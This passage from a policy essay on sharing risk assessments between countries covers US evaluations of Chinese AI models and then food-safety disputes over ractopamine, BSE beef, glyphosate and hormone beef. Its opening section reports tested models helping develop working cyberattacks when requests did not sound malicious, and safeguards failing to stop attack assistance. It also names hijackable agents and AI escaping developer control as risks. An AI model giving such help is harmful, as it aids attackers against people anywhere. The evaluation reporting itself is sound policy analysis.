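CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times higher. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the leading American ones.

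DeepSeek's own tests had put the gap at about two months. Both figures can be honest, because the gap depends heavily on the subject:

| Type of task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| Rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

CAISI gave five subjects equal weight and committed to the tests in advance, so it couldn't pick tests afterward to make DeepSeek look bad. It also reported that DeepSeek's model was cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven tests, the opposite of its 2025 finding on cost. But outsiders can't check the program-rewriting test because it is secret. CAISI also chose to express the result as a lag in months, which matters most to someone tracking who is ahead in AI. A government worried about cyberattacks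 needs to know what criminals could do with a model that solves 32% of the hacking challenges.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, is the closest of these to an ordinary laboratory report. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that the Chinese company Z.ai recommended, because scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. Publicly known attacks never hijacked the model, and it refused most plainly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused to help develop working attacks when the request didn't sound malicious, and it answered more sensitive questions about biology than the American models did. The report has no section on political narratives.

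For the safeguard tests in its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used American models with their companies' extra filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own computers without any filters that Z.ai's service might add. CAISI disclosed this and warned that results through Z.ai's service might differ. The set-up is right for judging what people get when they download GLM-5.2, but less fair for comparing how responsible the companies are.

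Later in July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model scored 32.2% on hacking ability, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models. *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (The Decoder) adds that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks. These results are harder to dismiss as American propaganda because British testers shared the work, although Britain is a close ally of the United States.

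CAISI's tests seem to be mostly measurement, and the policy lies in what it chooses to test and how politicians describe the results. On NIST's list of CAISI's publications, all the assessments of particular models since June 2025 are of Chinese ones, with American models included only for comparison. The UK institute had the opposite bias. A former official who led AI diplomacy at the US State Department complains in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that the institute had published tests only of American models until 2026.

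The same official wants CAISI's tests to support restrictions on Chinese models, and overstates one of CAISI's findings. In the article, the official claims that CAISI has found alignment with the Communist Party deepening "with every new Chinese model" across languages. But when CAISI tested the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking, it found the model about as censored in Chinese as a previous DeepSeek model and less censored in English. Readers could spot the error because CAISI had published its results.

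Governments don't always publish their test results. The former official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release in January 2025, but the Commerce Department then held the results for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do. Any country counting on American testers had to do without the results while people were downloading the model.

### China's own institutions

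China also assesses AI for itself. Under rules from 2023, companies that offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment, and their systems must uphold "core socialist values". The Chinese and American governments disagree here about what counts as harm. An American test can fault an answer about Taiwan for following the Communist Party's position, and a Chinese test can fail an answer for departing from it. The two countries could share transcripts of such answers, but they could not share a judgment of whether the answers were acceptable.

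They have more in common on hacking and biological weapons, and China has organisations that could work on them with foreign evaluators. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's study had contributors from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a government research academy for information technology, among others. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in talks with foreign safety institutes. None of these bodies belongs to the Network, whose members include the United States, the EU and Japan.

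The Chinese government prefers other venues. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai, that would emphasise both governing AI and helping developing countries use it. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want a global system centred on the United Nations, and criticise export controls as zero-sum thinking. Their argument about cross-border harm is good regardless of who makes it, but China would gain from weaker export controls and from a forum that the United States doesn't lead.

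Chinese companies may be growing more cautious of their own accord. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3. A researcher at Concordia AI, which studies AI safety in China, believed it was the first time a Chinese company had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

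### Which risks each country can handle alone

Supporters of national control make a strong argument that compliance with a treaty would be hard to verify. Inspectors would need access to highly secret laboratories, and a country that cheated might gain a decisive lead. A treaty would also put more pressure on the assessors. If one finding could pause development everywhere, every government with a leading AI company would have a reason to influence it.

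Supporters of common limits can answer that keeping assessments national doesn't keep the danger out. The United States could conclude that a Chinese model was dangerous and ban it, but criminals elsewhere would still have the weights. They can add that secrecy is a weaker excuse for keeping assessments national when a model is free to download. After Z.ai published GLM-5.3, both CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute evaluated it. The Japanese institute found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled since the previous version, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Neither institute needed the other's permission, and they could have compared findings without revealing much.

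Common limits are better for some risks, and national control for others. For each risk, a government can ask how much of the damage it would avoid by restricting AI only at home.

| Risk | Who is mainly hurt | Would a restriction at home work? | What suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Job applicants where companies use it | Yes | National rules |
| Chatbots that harm children | Children where the service is available | Mostly | National rules |
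| Agents that attackers can hijack | Their users, and anyone the agents then attack | Partly | National rules and shared test results |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons | People anywhere | Very little | A common minimum |
| AI that escapes its developer's control | People anywhere | Very little | A common minimum |

One model can appear in several rows, so countries might accept a common minimum standard for its hacking ability and still make their own rules about its use in hiring. A country could also set stricter rules than the minimum, although these would add little protection against attacks from abroad.

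An agreement wouldn't need every country at first, because only a few have companies that can build the most capable models. CAISI estimates that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone could download, matched the hacking ability of an American model released only four months earlier. This suggests that if an agreement without China had made American companies withhold that ability entirely, people would have gained about four months to repair the software it could attack.

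## Same data, different answers: ractopamine, British beef and glyphosate

Ractopamine is a feed drug that makes pigs and cattle grow faster and leaner. American farmers may use it, and the United States wanted other countries to accept the meat. In 1996 the European Union had banned the use of beta-agonists, the class of drugs that includes ractopamine, to fatten animals. JECFA and EFSA both examined the same experiment on human volunteers and disagreed about whether it could support a safe limit. Ractopamine is therefore a good test of whether competent assessors agree when governments want different things.

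### An experiment on six men

Beta-agonists act on the same receptors as adrenaline, so the main worry about residues in meat is a racing heart. When JECFA first reviewed ractopamine in the early 1990s, it couldn't identify a dose without such effects, so it set no acceptable daily intake (ADI). The manufacturer, Elanco, then sponsored a trial whose protocol it developed with the US Food and Drug Administration. *Ractopamine (addendum)*, by Ungemach, describes the trial and how JECFA used it in 2004.

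Six healthy young men took a placebo and then 5, 10, 15, 25 and 40 mg of ractopamine, with two days between doses. After 15 mg their hearts beat about 20 times a minute faster than normal, and after 40 mg about 50 times faster. One man left the trial before the largest dose because he could feel his heart pounding. At 10 mg the researchers saw only minor effects, and at 5 mg apparently none. JECFA therefore started from 5 mg:

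5 mg ÷ 75 kg (the men's average weight) = 67 µg per kg of body weight

67 µg per kg ÷ 50 = 1.3 µg per kg a day, which JECFA rounded to 1

1 µg per kg × 60 kg = 60 µg a day for a 60 kg adult

The safety factor of 50 was a factor of 10 for differences between people, multiplied by 5 to protect sensitive individuals and allow for the small number of men studied. JECFA didn't need a factor for the difference between animals and humans. It then proposed a limit of 10 µg per kg for muscle, so a 60 kg adult would have to eat 6 kg of meat at that limit in a day to reach the ADI. Liver and kidney contain more ractopamine than muscle.

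### What EFSA found wrong with it

In EFSA's *Safety evaluation of ractopamine* (2009), an expert panel accepted much of JECFA's work. The panel agreed that the drug was unlikely to cause cancer and that the human trial was the most important evidence. It would have reached similar residue limits for pigs if it had accepted the ADI, but it did not accept that 5 mg was a no-effect dose.

The panel calculated that a trial of six people had less than a 20% chance of detecting a 10% change in how much blood the heart pumps. Reaching the usual 80% chance would have taken about 60 people. Another calculation shows how little six people can prove. If none of them reacts to a dose, the share of the population that would react could still be as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence:

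1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 0.39

With 60 people the figure falls to about 5%. By the same arithmetic, an AI model that fails six independent attempts at a hacking task could have a true success rate as high as 39%.

EFSA's panel then looked at each man separately. After 5 mg, the upper blood pressure reading rose more than it had after the placebo in four of the six men, and the lower reading did so in five. The panel admitted that this could be chance. If the drug did nothing and each man was equally likely to score higher or lower, at least five of the six would score higher on a given measurement about 11% of the time, and the panel looked at seven measurements, which made such a result more likely to appear in at least one. The panel had shown only that nobody could rule out an effect of 5 mg on the heart.

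JECFA had tried to cover this uncertainty with a safety factor of 50. EFSA's panel thought that was too small to protect children and people with heart disease, but it refused to propose a larger one because, with so many uncertainties, any estimate would be more or less arbitrary. It concluded that the trial could not support an ADI. EFSA was less strict with TFA, for which its experts used an extra safety factor to make up for missing studies, although they had a starting dose they trusted.

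Some other starting points for ractopamine would have given much the same answer as JECFA's. Only the first row below is JECFA's own calculation. The other rows apply its factor of 50, or the usual 100 for animal studies, to figures that the two bodies reported.

| Starting point | Dose, µg per kg | Safety factor | Resulting ADI, µg per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six men, no visible effect | 67 | 50 | 1.3 |
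| Six men, lowest statistical estimate | 35 | 50 | 0.7 |
| Monkeys dosed daily for a year | 125 | 100 | 1.25 |
| Dogs given a single dose | 2 | 100 | 0.02 |

JECFA thought monkeys were a better guide than dogs to how people would respond, and its secretariat later said the monkey studies supported the ADI. EFSA's panel didn't think the evidence showed that monkeys were a better guide. It also distrusted the monkey studies because animals given a beta-agonist every day become less sensitive to it, while a person might eat ractopamine in a single meal. Basing residue limits on the dog studies would have amounted to a ban, since every residue measurement available to EFSA was above the resulting limits.

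The two bodies even disagreed about the purpose of the trial. EFSA called it a preliminary study for choosing doses, not meant to find a no-effect level. But Ungemach says that finding one was an aim, and the title of the original report includes the words "determination of a no-effect dose", so JECFA seems to be right. EFSA had obtained the original reports from the manufacturer and plotted each man's readings. Yet JECFA's secretariat told governments that EFSA had relied on JECFA's published evaluation and had not considered the original data, according to an official record reproduced by the University of Reading (2011).

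Fritz Ungemach, who drafted JECFA's evaluation, worked at the University of Leipzig, inside the EU, so the scientists did not simply follow their governments' positions. But politics affected what EFSA looked for. In 2007 the EU opposed the limits in a Codex committee because European law didn't allow beta-agonists for growth. The committee went ahead because this wasn't a scientific objection. The European Commission then asked EFSA whether there were "any scientific grounds for concern" about JECFA's assessment.

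*EU Opposition to Maximum Residue Levels (MRLs) for Ractopamine in Codex*, from the American Institute in Taiwan (the unofficial US embassy), argues from this sequence that the EU went looking for science to support its law. The suspicion is reasonable, and the question was one-sided. But the trial included only six men, regardless of who asked the question. EFSA was probably right that it could not establish a no-effect dose. JECFA may also have been right that the meat was safe, because a consumer at the ADI would take in less than a sixtieth of the dose per kilogram that had no visible effect on the men. A trial of 60 people might have settled much of the argument, but governments voted without such a trial.

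### Sixty-nine votes to sixty-seven

China, by contrast, objected because JECFA's limits covered only muscle, liver, kidney and fat, while many Chinese people also eat pig lungs and other organs. China sent JECFA its own residue studies. In 2010 JECFA confirmed its limits, estimating that people would take in about half the ADI. It accepted that lungs might contain more of the drug, but pointed out that people generally eat lung in place of other meat. China still wanted a full assessment of the organs, and told Codex in 2011 that it could consider the limits once the safety questions had been answered.

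The ractopamine limits had been waiting at the last step before adoption since 2008. *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance* (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012) records that Codex members voted 68 to 59 in 2011 against holding a vote on them. The next year Ghana asked for a vote again. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) describes three ballots in July 2012, in which members agreed by 92 to 41 to vote in secret, by 68 to 64 to decide the matter at that meeting, and by 69 to 67 to adopt the limits.

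Seven members abstained in the final vote, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012). The adopted limits were 10 µg per kg in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney. Food Safety News' *Codex votes 69-67 to advance ractopamine limits for beef and pork* notes that they were stricter than American law, which allowed 50 µg per kg in pork and 30 in beef. The United States still wanted the limits because a Codex limit would make it easier to challenge countries that allowed no residue.

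The EU said on the day of the vote that its law would stay in place. In October its ministers considered a draft, the Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), which supported keeping the ban because of the scientific uncertainty EFSA had found and ethical concerns about animal health and welfare. Better data could have resolved the scientific uncertainty but not the ethical concerns. The draft recognised a need for EFSA to look at the science again and asked the Commission to ensure that exporting countries ran separate ractopamine-free supply chains.

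China kept its ban too, and exporters adapted because its market was so large. In 2019 China suspended imports of Canadian meat after inspectors found ractopamine in a pork shipment and investigators discovered forged export certificates. That year the meat companies Tyson and JBS said they would stop accepting American pigs raised on the drug. In a January 2020 trade agreement with the United States, China promised to carry out a risk assessment of ractopamine in consultation with American experts.

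The Codex vote therefore changed little in the two biggest pork markets. It may have been more useful to a government that wanted to open its market and needed an outside authority to cite. Alemanno and Capodieci note that Taiwan announced plans in August 2012 to allow some ractopamine in imported beef.

### Zilpaterol: agreed science, another vote

In 2012 the EU and others opposed asking JECFA to assess zilpaterol, a related growth drug for cattle. They said the work would waste time and money because they would never agree to a limit. The American delegates replied that nobody should judge a substance before the scientists had finished assessing it. Codex went ahead with the assessment, which was fair to the countries that hadn't made up their minds.

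In 2023, governments accepted JECFA's assessment almost unanimously, according to Leprêtre (2024). Thailand and a few others did not object to the method but wanted it to cover more of the organs their people eat. Members still had to vote twice on the limits, by 86 to 51 to move them to the final step and by 88 to 49 to adopt them.

| | Ractopamine, 2012 | Zilpaterol, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in muscle, µg per kg | 10 | 0.5 |
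| Limit in liver, µg per kg | 40 | 3.5 |
| Limit in kidney, µg per kg | 90 | 3.3 |
| Did governments accept JECFA's assessment? | The EU and China disputed it | Almost all did |
| Votes for and against adoption | 69 to 67 | 88 to 49 |
| Abstentions | 7 | 11 |
| Share of votes in favour | 51% | 64% |

The larger majority may partly reflect the agreement about the science, though other things had changed in eleven years. Yet 49 votes still went against limits that hardly anyone called unsafe. The opponents disliked giving healthy animals drugs to fatten them. The EU said it would not import the meat, and China complained that voting had "undermined the principle of consensus" (Food Safety News, *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter*, 2023).

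Zilpaterol is an encouraging precedent for sharing AI assessments between countries, because governments accepted the same science and then made different decisions at home. They fought over the common limit, and would have had much less to fight about if the shared assessment had come without one.

### Why the rules for disagreeing didn't help

Codex Alimentarius' *Statements of Principle Concerning the Role of Science* let members weigh "other legitimate factors" alongside the science if these are relevant to consumers' health or fair trade. Under further criteria, which an FAO ethics panel summarised, members should document how such a factor affects a decision and make sure it doesn't alter the science or create an unjustified trade barrier.

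Animal welfare and a general dislike of growth drugs don't fit easily within these limits. Supporters of both drugs argued that a national ban on growth promoters was outside Codex's scope, while opponents replied that consumers' concerns did count. In 2023 Codex paused its work on guidance that might have clarified the question.

The principles also allow a member to abstain from accepting a standard, without blocking the others, when members agree on how much health protection is necessary but differ about other considerations. In theory the EU could have abstained, kept its ban and let the other members adopt the limits.

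The condition wasn't met for ractopamine, because the EU and China disputed the safety of the meat. It was met, or nearly met, for zilpaterol, and several countries urged the opponents to abstain from acceptance. But abstaining would not have protected them in a trade dispute. Under the World Trade Organization's SPS Agreement, a measure based on a Codex standard is presumed to comply with the rules, and a country that wants stricter protection has to justify it scientifically. Exporters could still use the standard against a government that abstained, so opponents had good reason to vote no. Codex had also abolished its formal procedure for accepting standards in 2005, so it was unclear what abstaining from acceptance meant in practice.

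Britain, with China's support, tried to solve this at the 2023 meeting by proposing a footnote saying that countries should trade meat produced with zilpaterol only "on the basis of mutual agreement". Some members thought the footnote would create second-class standards, and others complained that it had arrived too late. The legal offices of the two parent UN agencies generally advised against footnotes that recorded how members had reached a decision, though the chair noted that this one was about how to apply the standard.

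Opponents of the footnote also had a good point about poorer countries. Some governments that banned zilpaterol on their own farms wanted a Codex limit so that they could check imported meat against it. They did not want to force the drug on anybody, and they might have struggled to set a limit themselves.

### France and British beef

In August 1999 the European Commission allowed Britain to export beef again, three years after banning exports over BSE. The meat had to be boneless and come from cattle between six and 30 months old, born after 1 August 1996, by which time Britain was enforcing stricter feed controls.

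France's new food safety agency, AFSSA, reviewed the scheme for the French government and advised in September that the risk was not fully under control. It was worried that BSE might spread in ways nobody had identified, and that scientists knew too little about where in an animal's body the infection could be found. France kept its ban. The EU's senior scientific panel before EFSA existed was the Scientific Steering Committee, chaired by a Frenchman, Gérard Pascal. In October it examined the French arguments and unanimously saw no reason to change its advice.

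The two groups had much the same evidence but answered different questions. The committee had considered whether beef from the scheme was about as safe as beef from elsewhere in the EU, while AFSSA considered whether the risk was fully controlled. A scientist could believe that British beef was as safe as German beef and still doubt whether the risk was fully controlled.

France also had a recent reason to fear missing a danger. In March 1999 a special court convicted a former junior health minister over blood contaminated with HIV. The conviction helps to explain why ministers took the more worrying opinion so seriously, though it doesn't show that AFSSA's scientists adjusted their findings.

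In 2000 British vets confirmed BSE in a cow born just after August 1996. AFSSA's doubts therefore had some basis, although the committee had never promised that the risk was zero. The EU's highest court ruled in December 2001 that France had broken EU law by keeping the ban. France lifted it in October 2002, after AFSSA changed its advice.

### Glyphosate and the word "hazard"

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November, EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans.

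The usual explanation is that IARC assesses hazards and EFSA assesses risks, but this can't be the whole explanation, because EFSA's conclusion was also about the hazard. IARC doesn't estimate how many people a substance will harm, and it puts red meat in the same category as glyphosate. EFSA was advising on whether to keep glyphosate on the market, so it also looked at exposure and proposed an ADI of 0.5 mg per kg.

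IARC and EFSA were partly assessing different things. IARC considered both pure glyphosate and commercial weedkillers, which contain other chemicals, while EFSA's conclusion was about glyphosate alone. IARC used only publicly available evidence, but EFSA and the German agency that drafted its assessment also had unpublished company studies.

Even where IARC and the European assessors had the same results, they judged them differently. In one old study, kidney tumours appeared in 1 of 49 undosed male mice, and in 0 of 49, 1 of 50 and 3 of 50 mice at rising doses. IARC found a statistically significant trend across the four groups. The European assessors gave more weight to comparing each dosed group with the undosed mice, and a difference of 3 tumours to 1 could easily be chance. They also considered how often such tumours appeared in undosed mice in other studies. Both methods are reasonable,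 but a pattern that depends on three mice is weak evidence either way.

A third group of experts, who assess pesticide residues for the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency, concluded in 2016 that glyphosate in the diet was unlikely to cause cancer in people. This was compatible with IARC's finding, because a chemical might harm farm workers who spray it for years without harming people who eat traces of it in bread.

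Governments then relied on the answer that fit their laws. California requires warnings about chemicals that IARC has linked to cancer, so it added glyphosate to its list in 2017. The EU considers risk as well as hazard when deciding whether to approve a weedkiller, and renewed glyphosate's approval in 2017 and 2023.

### Data, question or standard of proof

Assessors can disagree because they have different data, because they answer different questions, or because they want different amounts of proof.

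| Dispute | Data | Question | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ractopamine: JECFA and EFSA | Same human trial | Nearly the same | Main cause: are six men enough? |
| Ractopamine: JECFA and China | China added its own studies | Main cause: which organs do people eat? | Not the main issue |
| British beef | Mostly the same | As safe as other beef, or fully controlled? | France wanted more certainty |
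| Glyphosate | Partly different | Different products and routes of exposure | Different tests of the same tumours |
| Zilpaterol | Accepted | Accepted, with a few requests for more organs | Accepted |

Missing data are the easiest cause of disagreement to deal with. China sent its residue studies and JECFA examined them, which at least narrowed the argument to lungs and other organs. Other disputes arise because groups answered different questions, and assessors can prevent many of these by printing the question next to the answer. "Probably carcinogenic" and "unlikely to cause cancer through the diet" look much less contradictory once readers know what each group was asked.

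The standard of proof is harder to agree on, because it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Ractopamine makes pork cheaper to produce but doesn't treat any disease, so if it were wrongly judged unsafe, a European who already disapproved of it would lose little, while an American pig farmer would lose a market. Assessors could leave the choice of standard to governments by reporting that the ADI is 1 µg per kg if a government accepts 5 mg as a no-effect dose, and that there is no ADI if it doesn't.

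Under the 2002 EU regulation that created EFSA, EFSA and a national agency that disagree substantially about the science must resolve the disagreement or publish a joint document explaining the contested points and the uncertainties in the data. JECFA and EFSA had no such duty over ractopamine. A joint document could have corrected their mistakes about each other's work and shown governments, before they voted, that the main scientific dispute was about what data from six men could prove.

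## Hormone beef: what happens when an assessment carries legal force

Countries fought over the ractopamine vote because a Codex limit can count against a country in a trade dispute. In 1995 Codex members had voted almost as narrowly on hormones that make cattle grow faster, and that disagreement led to a trade case. Europe lost but has kept its ban on the meat. In the case, some of JECFA's scientists, who had advised every government, also ended up acting much like witnesses for one side.

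### The bargain in the SPS Agreement

The SPS Agreement came into force with the World Trade Organization (WTO) in January 1995. Peel (2004), in *Risk Regulation Under the WTO SPS Agreement*, explains that the negotiators wanted national health rules to converge so that the rules would obstruct trade less. They didn't insist on identical rules, because countries differ in climate, disease and how much risk they accept. Under the agreement, each country chooses how much protection it wants, but it must be able to support its measures with science.

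| Article | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | Measures must rest on scientific principles, and countries may not maintain them "without sufficient scientific evidence" |
| 3.3 | A country may be stricter than the international standard if it has a scientific justification |
| 5.1 | Countries must base their measures on an assessment of the risks |
| 5.7 | Where the evidence is insufficient, a country may act provisionally, but it must look for more evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time |

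In terms of the earlier decision rule, each country sets its own break-even probability, and the WTO checks only whether there is evidence of a risk. But a country that calls its ban a health measure can't defend it by saying its people dislike how farmers produce the food.

### How the ban began

European suspicion of growth hormones dates from about 1980, when Italian inspectors found a synthetic oestrogen called DES in baby food made from veal. Doctors had already linked DES to a rare cancer in the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. Shoppers boycotted veal, and in 1981 European ministers banned hormones for farm animals. They exempted five that farmers used to fatten cattle, pending scientific review. Three of these occur naturally (oestradiol, progesterone and testosterone) and two are synthetic (trenbolone and zeranol).

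An expert group under the British scientist Eric Lamming reported in 1982 that the natural hormones were safe if farmers used them properly. Ministers banned all five hormones, natural and synthetic, for fattening in 1985, before the group had finished its work on the synthetic ones. The European Court of Justice annulled that law on procedural grounds, and ministers passed it again in March 1988. From January 1989, Europe also turned away imported meat from treated cattle.

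The ministers had mixed motives. Consumer groups and the European Parliament wanted a ban, and differences between national rules were hindering trade within Europe. Europe also had more beef than it could sell, so it had little use for a drug that would increase production.

Many American farmers used the hormones, and the United States answered with tariffs in 1989. Under the trade rules then in force, either side could block a formal ruling. The WTO ended that veto, and the SPS Agreement gave Codex standards legal weight just as Codex was about to vote on the hormones. JECFA had found the residues safe when farmers followed good practice. In July 1995 Codex members accepted that conclusion by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. They set residue limits for the two synthetic hormones and decided that the natural ones needed none. The United States began its WTO complaint six months later,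 and Canada followed.

### The 1998 ruling

A panel of three heard both complaints and reported in August 1997. According to the WTO's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), the panel found that Europe had neither based its ban on a risk assessment nor justified its departure from the Codex standards. It also found that Europe was stricter about hormones than about comparable risks, in a way that discriminated against foreign producers or was a disguised restriction on trade.

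The panel described risk assessment as a scientific examination of facts and left value judgements to risk management. It then used this distinction to exclude evidence. Europe had argued that some farmers would give cattle too much hormone or put it in the wrong place, and that inspectors would miss some of the contaminated meat. The panel replied that these were "non-scientific factors" that belonged to risk management, not to the assessment.

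Europe appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, whose judges review panels' legal reasoning. In January 1998 they ruled that the panel's distinction between risk assessment and risk management had "no textual basis", because the SPS Agreement never mentions risk management. The judges wanted assessors to consider "the real world where people live and work and die", so an assessment could cover the ways people misuse a product as well as what it does in a laboratory.

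The WTO's Appellate Body was interpreting a treaty, and didn't say that separating assessment from management was bad policy. But its decision confirms Jasanoff's point about the boundary. By calling farmers' mistakes a management question, the panel had excluded one of Europe's best arguments without examining it. An AI developer could do the same by saying that criminals' attempts to remove a model's safeguards are a matter for the police and don't belong in the assessment.

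The judges also gave governments more freedom in choosing the science. A country may use an assessment by another country or an international organisation. The assessment doesn't have to quantify the risk or show that the risk exceeds some minimum size. It may present minority opinions alongside the mainstream view, and a responsible government may sometimes act on a minority opinion "coming from qualified and respected sources".

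Peel doubts that borrowing an assessment helps poorer countries as much as it seems to. A government that wants a rule different from the international one still needs people who can show how the evidence supports that rule.

### Why Europe still lost

Europe lost because it had no assessment of the particular risk its ban was meant to prevent. It relied on reports by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which showed in general terms that these hormones can cause cancer. The judges called this evidence relevant but not specific enough, because it didn't deal with the residues that people eat in meat from treated cattle. The studies that did examine those residues, including those by JECFA and Lamming's group, had concluded that they were safe if farmers followed good practice.

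Europe was right that farmers might not follow good practice, but it had never assessed how often that happened or what harm might result. The judges found one conference paper that set out a way to study the question, but it had no results from the countries exporting the meat.

A sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate, had no Codex standard. The United States and Canada had assessed it but refused to show the panel their studies, saying they were confidential. Europe lost on this hormone as well, because it had no assessment of its own.

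Europe did have one estimate of the risk. George Lucier, an American scientist advising the panel, said that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and estimated that one of those cases would come from eating meat from treated cattle. About half of the EU's 371 million people were women, which gives:

371 million ÷ 2 ÷ 1 million ≈ 190 cases

The judges multiplied the risk by the whole population and got 371. Spread over the women's lifetimes, 190 cases would be two or three a year, and no population study could detect them among millions of other breast cancers.

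A government could reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million risk, or refuse it because the hormones do nothing for the person eating the beef. The judges left that choice open. But Lucier hadn't studied residues in meat from treated cattle, and the judges decided that his opinion alone couldn't outweigh the studies of those residues.

### Seventeen studies

Europe missed its May 1999 deadline for complying with the ruling. WTO arbitrators then allowed the United States to put tariffs on European goods worth just under $117 million a year, which DTN (2025) calls small in the larger context of trade. Canada could do the same to goods worth 11.3 million Canadian dollars. The American tariffs were 100% and hit products such as Roquefort cheese. Even if they had ended all sales of the targeted goods to the United States, the loss would have been about 30 cents a year for each European.

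After losing the case, the European Commission paid for 17 studies of the hormones. An EU veterinary committee used these studies and other research to write the missing assessment. According to the WTO's *United States* (2008), the committee published its main opinion in April 1999 and reviewed it in 2000 and 2002.

The European committee disagreed with JECFA about how oestradiol causes cancer. JECFA thought it did so by acting as a hormone, so doses too small to have a hormonal effect were safe. The committee thought oestradiol could also damage DNA directly, so nobody could identify a safe dose.

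| | JECFA, 1999 | European committee, 1999 to 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| How oestradiol causes cancer | By acting as a hormone | Also by damaging DNA |
| Safe dose | Acceptable daily intake (ADI) of 0.05 µg per kg, or 3 µg a day for a 60 kg adult | None |
| Farmers' behaviour | Assumed good practice | Also considered misuse, which could leave up to several hundred times as much oestradiol as in untreated meat |

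As with dioxin, the central question was whether the substance has a safe dose. But for the new assessment, the committee had also looked at what happens when farmers misuse the hormones, which filled the gap the judges had found.

In 2003 Europe made its ban on oestradiol permanent. It kept the bans on the other five hormones as provisional measures under Article 5.7, arguing that the evidence on them was still insufficient. It then asked the United States and Canada to drop their tariffs. They refused, so Europe took them to the WTO.

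### When the shared assessors became a party

The new panel needed scientists to advise it on whether Europe's assessment was good enough. JECFA, two other international bodies and the governments in the case suggested names, and the list reached 71. Forty experts were available, and 35 sent in their details. Between them, the governments objected to all but one of these. The panel chose six, including Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis.

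Boisseau and Boobis had both worked on the JECFA assessments that Europe was now disputing. Boisseau had chaired JECFA's 1999 meeting on the natural hormones, and Boobis had been one of its two rapporteurs. Europe protested that the panel was asking the two scientists to judge criticism of their own work. The panel considered their experience an advantage. It said that scientists were used to reviewing new evidence, and that JECFA's reports expressed a consensus, not any individual's views.

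In October 2008 the Appellate Body ruled that consulting the two scientists had denied Europe a fair hearing, because there were "justifiable doubts" about their independence. The judges did not question the men's ability, and said they would expect an expert to have strong views. But the panel had asked the two whether Europe's assessment was adequate, and they had naturally compared it with JECFA's. Boisseau, for example, wanted evidence that JECFA's ADIs were not cautious enough. Europe disputed the idea of a safe dose, so that test took for granted much of what the case was about.

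Nobody had shown that Boisseau or Boobis acted in bad faith, and they were well placed to explain what JECFA had done and why. But JECFA's conclusions, which began as advice to governments, had become a standard that the United States and Canada could use against Europe. That gave the scientists who wrote the conclusions a stake in the result, whether they wanted one or not.

The ruling creates a problem for any field with few experts. Canada warned that excluding the two scientists would make it very difficult to find people who knew the subject. The same would be true in AI if the best evaluators all worked on a shared assessment and a government used it in a legal dispute, because there might be nobody suitable left to advise the judges. Some experts would have to stay out of the shared work from the beginning.

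The judges also told panels to ask only whether a country's assessment has "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" behind it, even if most scientists disagree, and not to look for the correct scientific answer themselves. They added that an assessment can't be completely separated from the level of protection a country has chosen. A government that wants to be stricter than Codex may need research that JECFA never did, although the level it chooses must not decide the results.

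Europe's assessment might well have passed this test, but the judges did not rule on it. They overturned the panel's findings against the new ban, left the sanctions in force and told the governments to start another case. After twelve years of litigation, there was still no final ruling on whether the ban was lawful.

### A quota instead of a verdict

The governments bargained instead. In 2009 Europe agreed to let in 20,000 tonnes a year of high-quality beef duty-free, rising to 45,000 tonnes from the fourth year, provided the cattle were raised without growth hormones. In return, EUbusiness reports, the United States would keep its sanctions at their already reduced level, $79 million below the original, and end them from the fourth year.

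Australia and other countries used so much of the quota that the United States threatened in 2016 to bring back its tariffs. A new deal in 2019 reserved 35,000 of the 45,000 tonnes for American farmers, phased in over seven years, according to EUbusiness. The US government expected annual sales to rise from $150 million to $420 million, as KLA's *Agreement Will Provide Greater Access For U.S. Beef To European Union* (2019) reports. All the beef still had to be hormone-free, and Europe didn't expect to import more in total, according to Euronews (2019).

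Neither side had to accept the other's science. Europe kept its ban, and American farmers got a market for a different product, mostly at the expense of other exporters.

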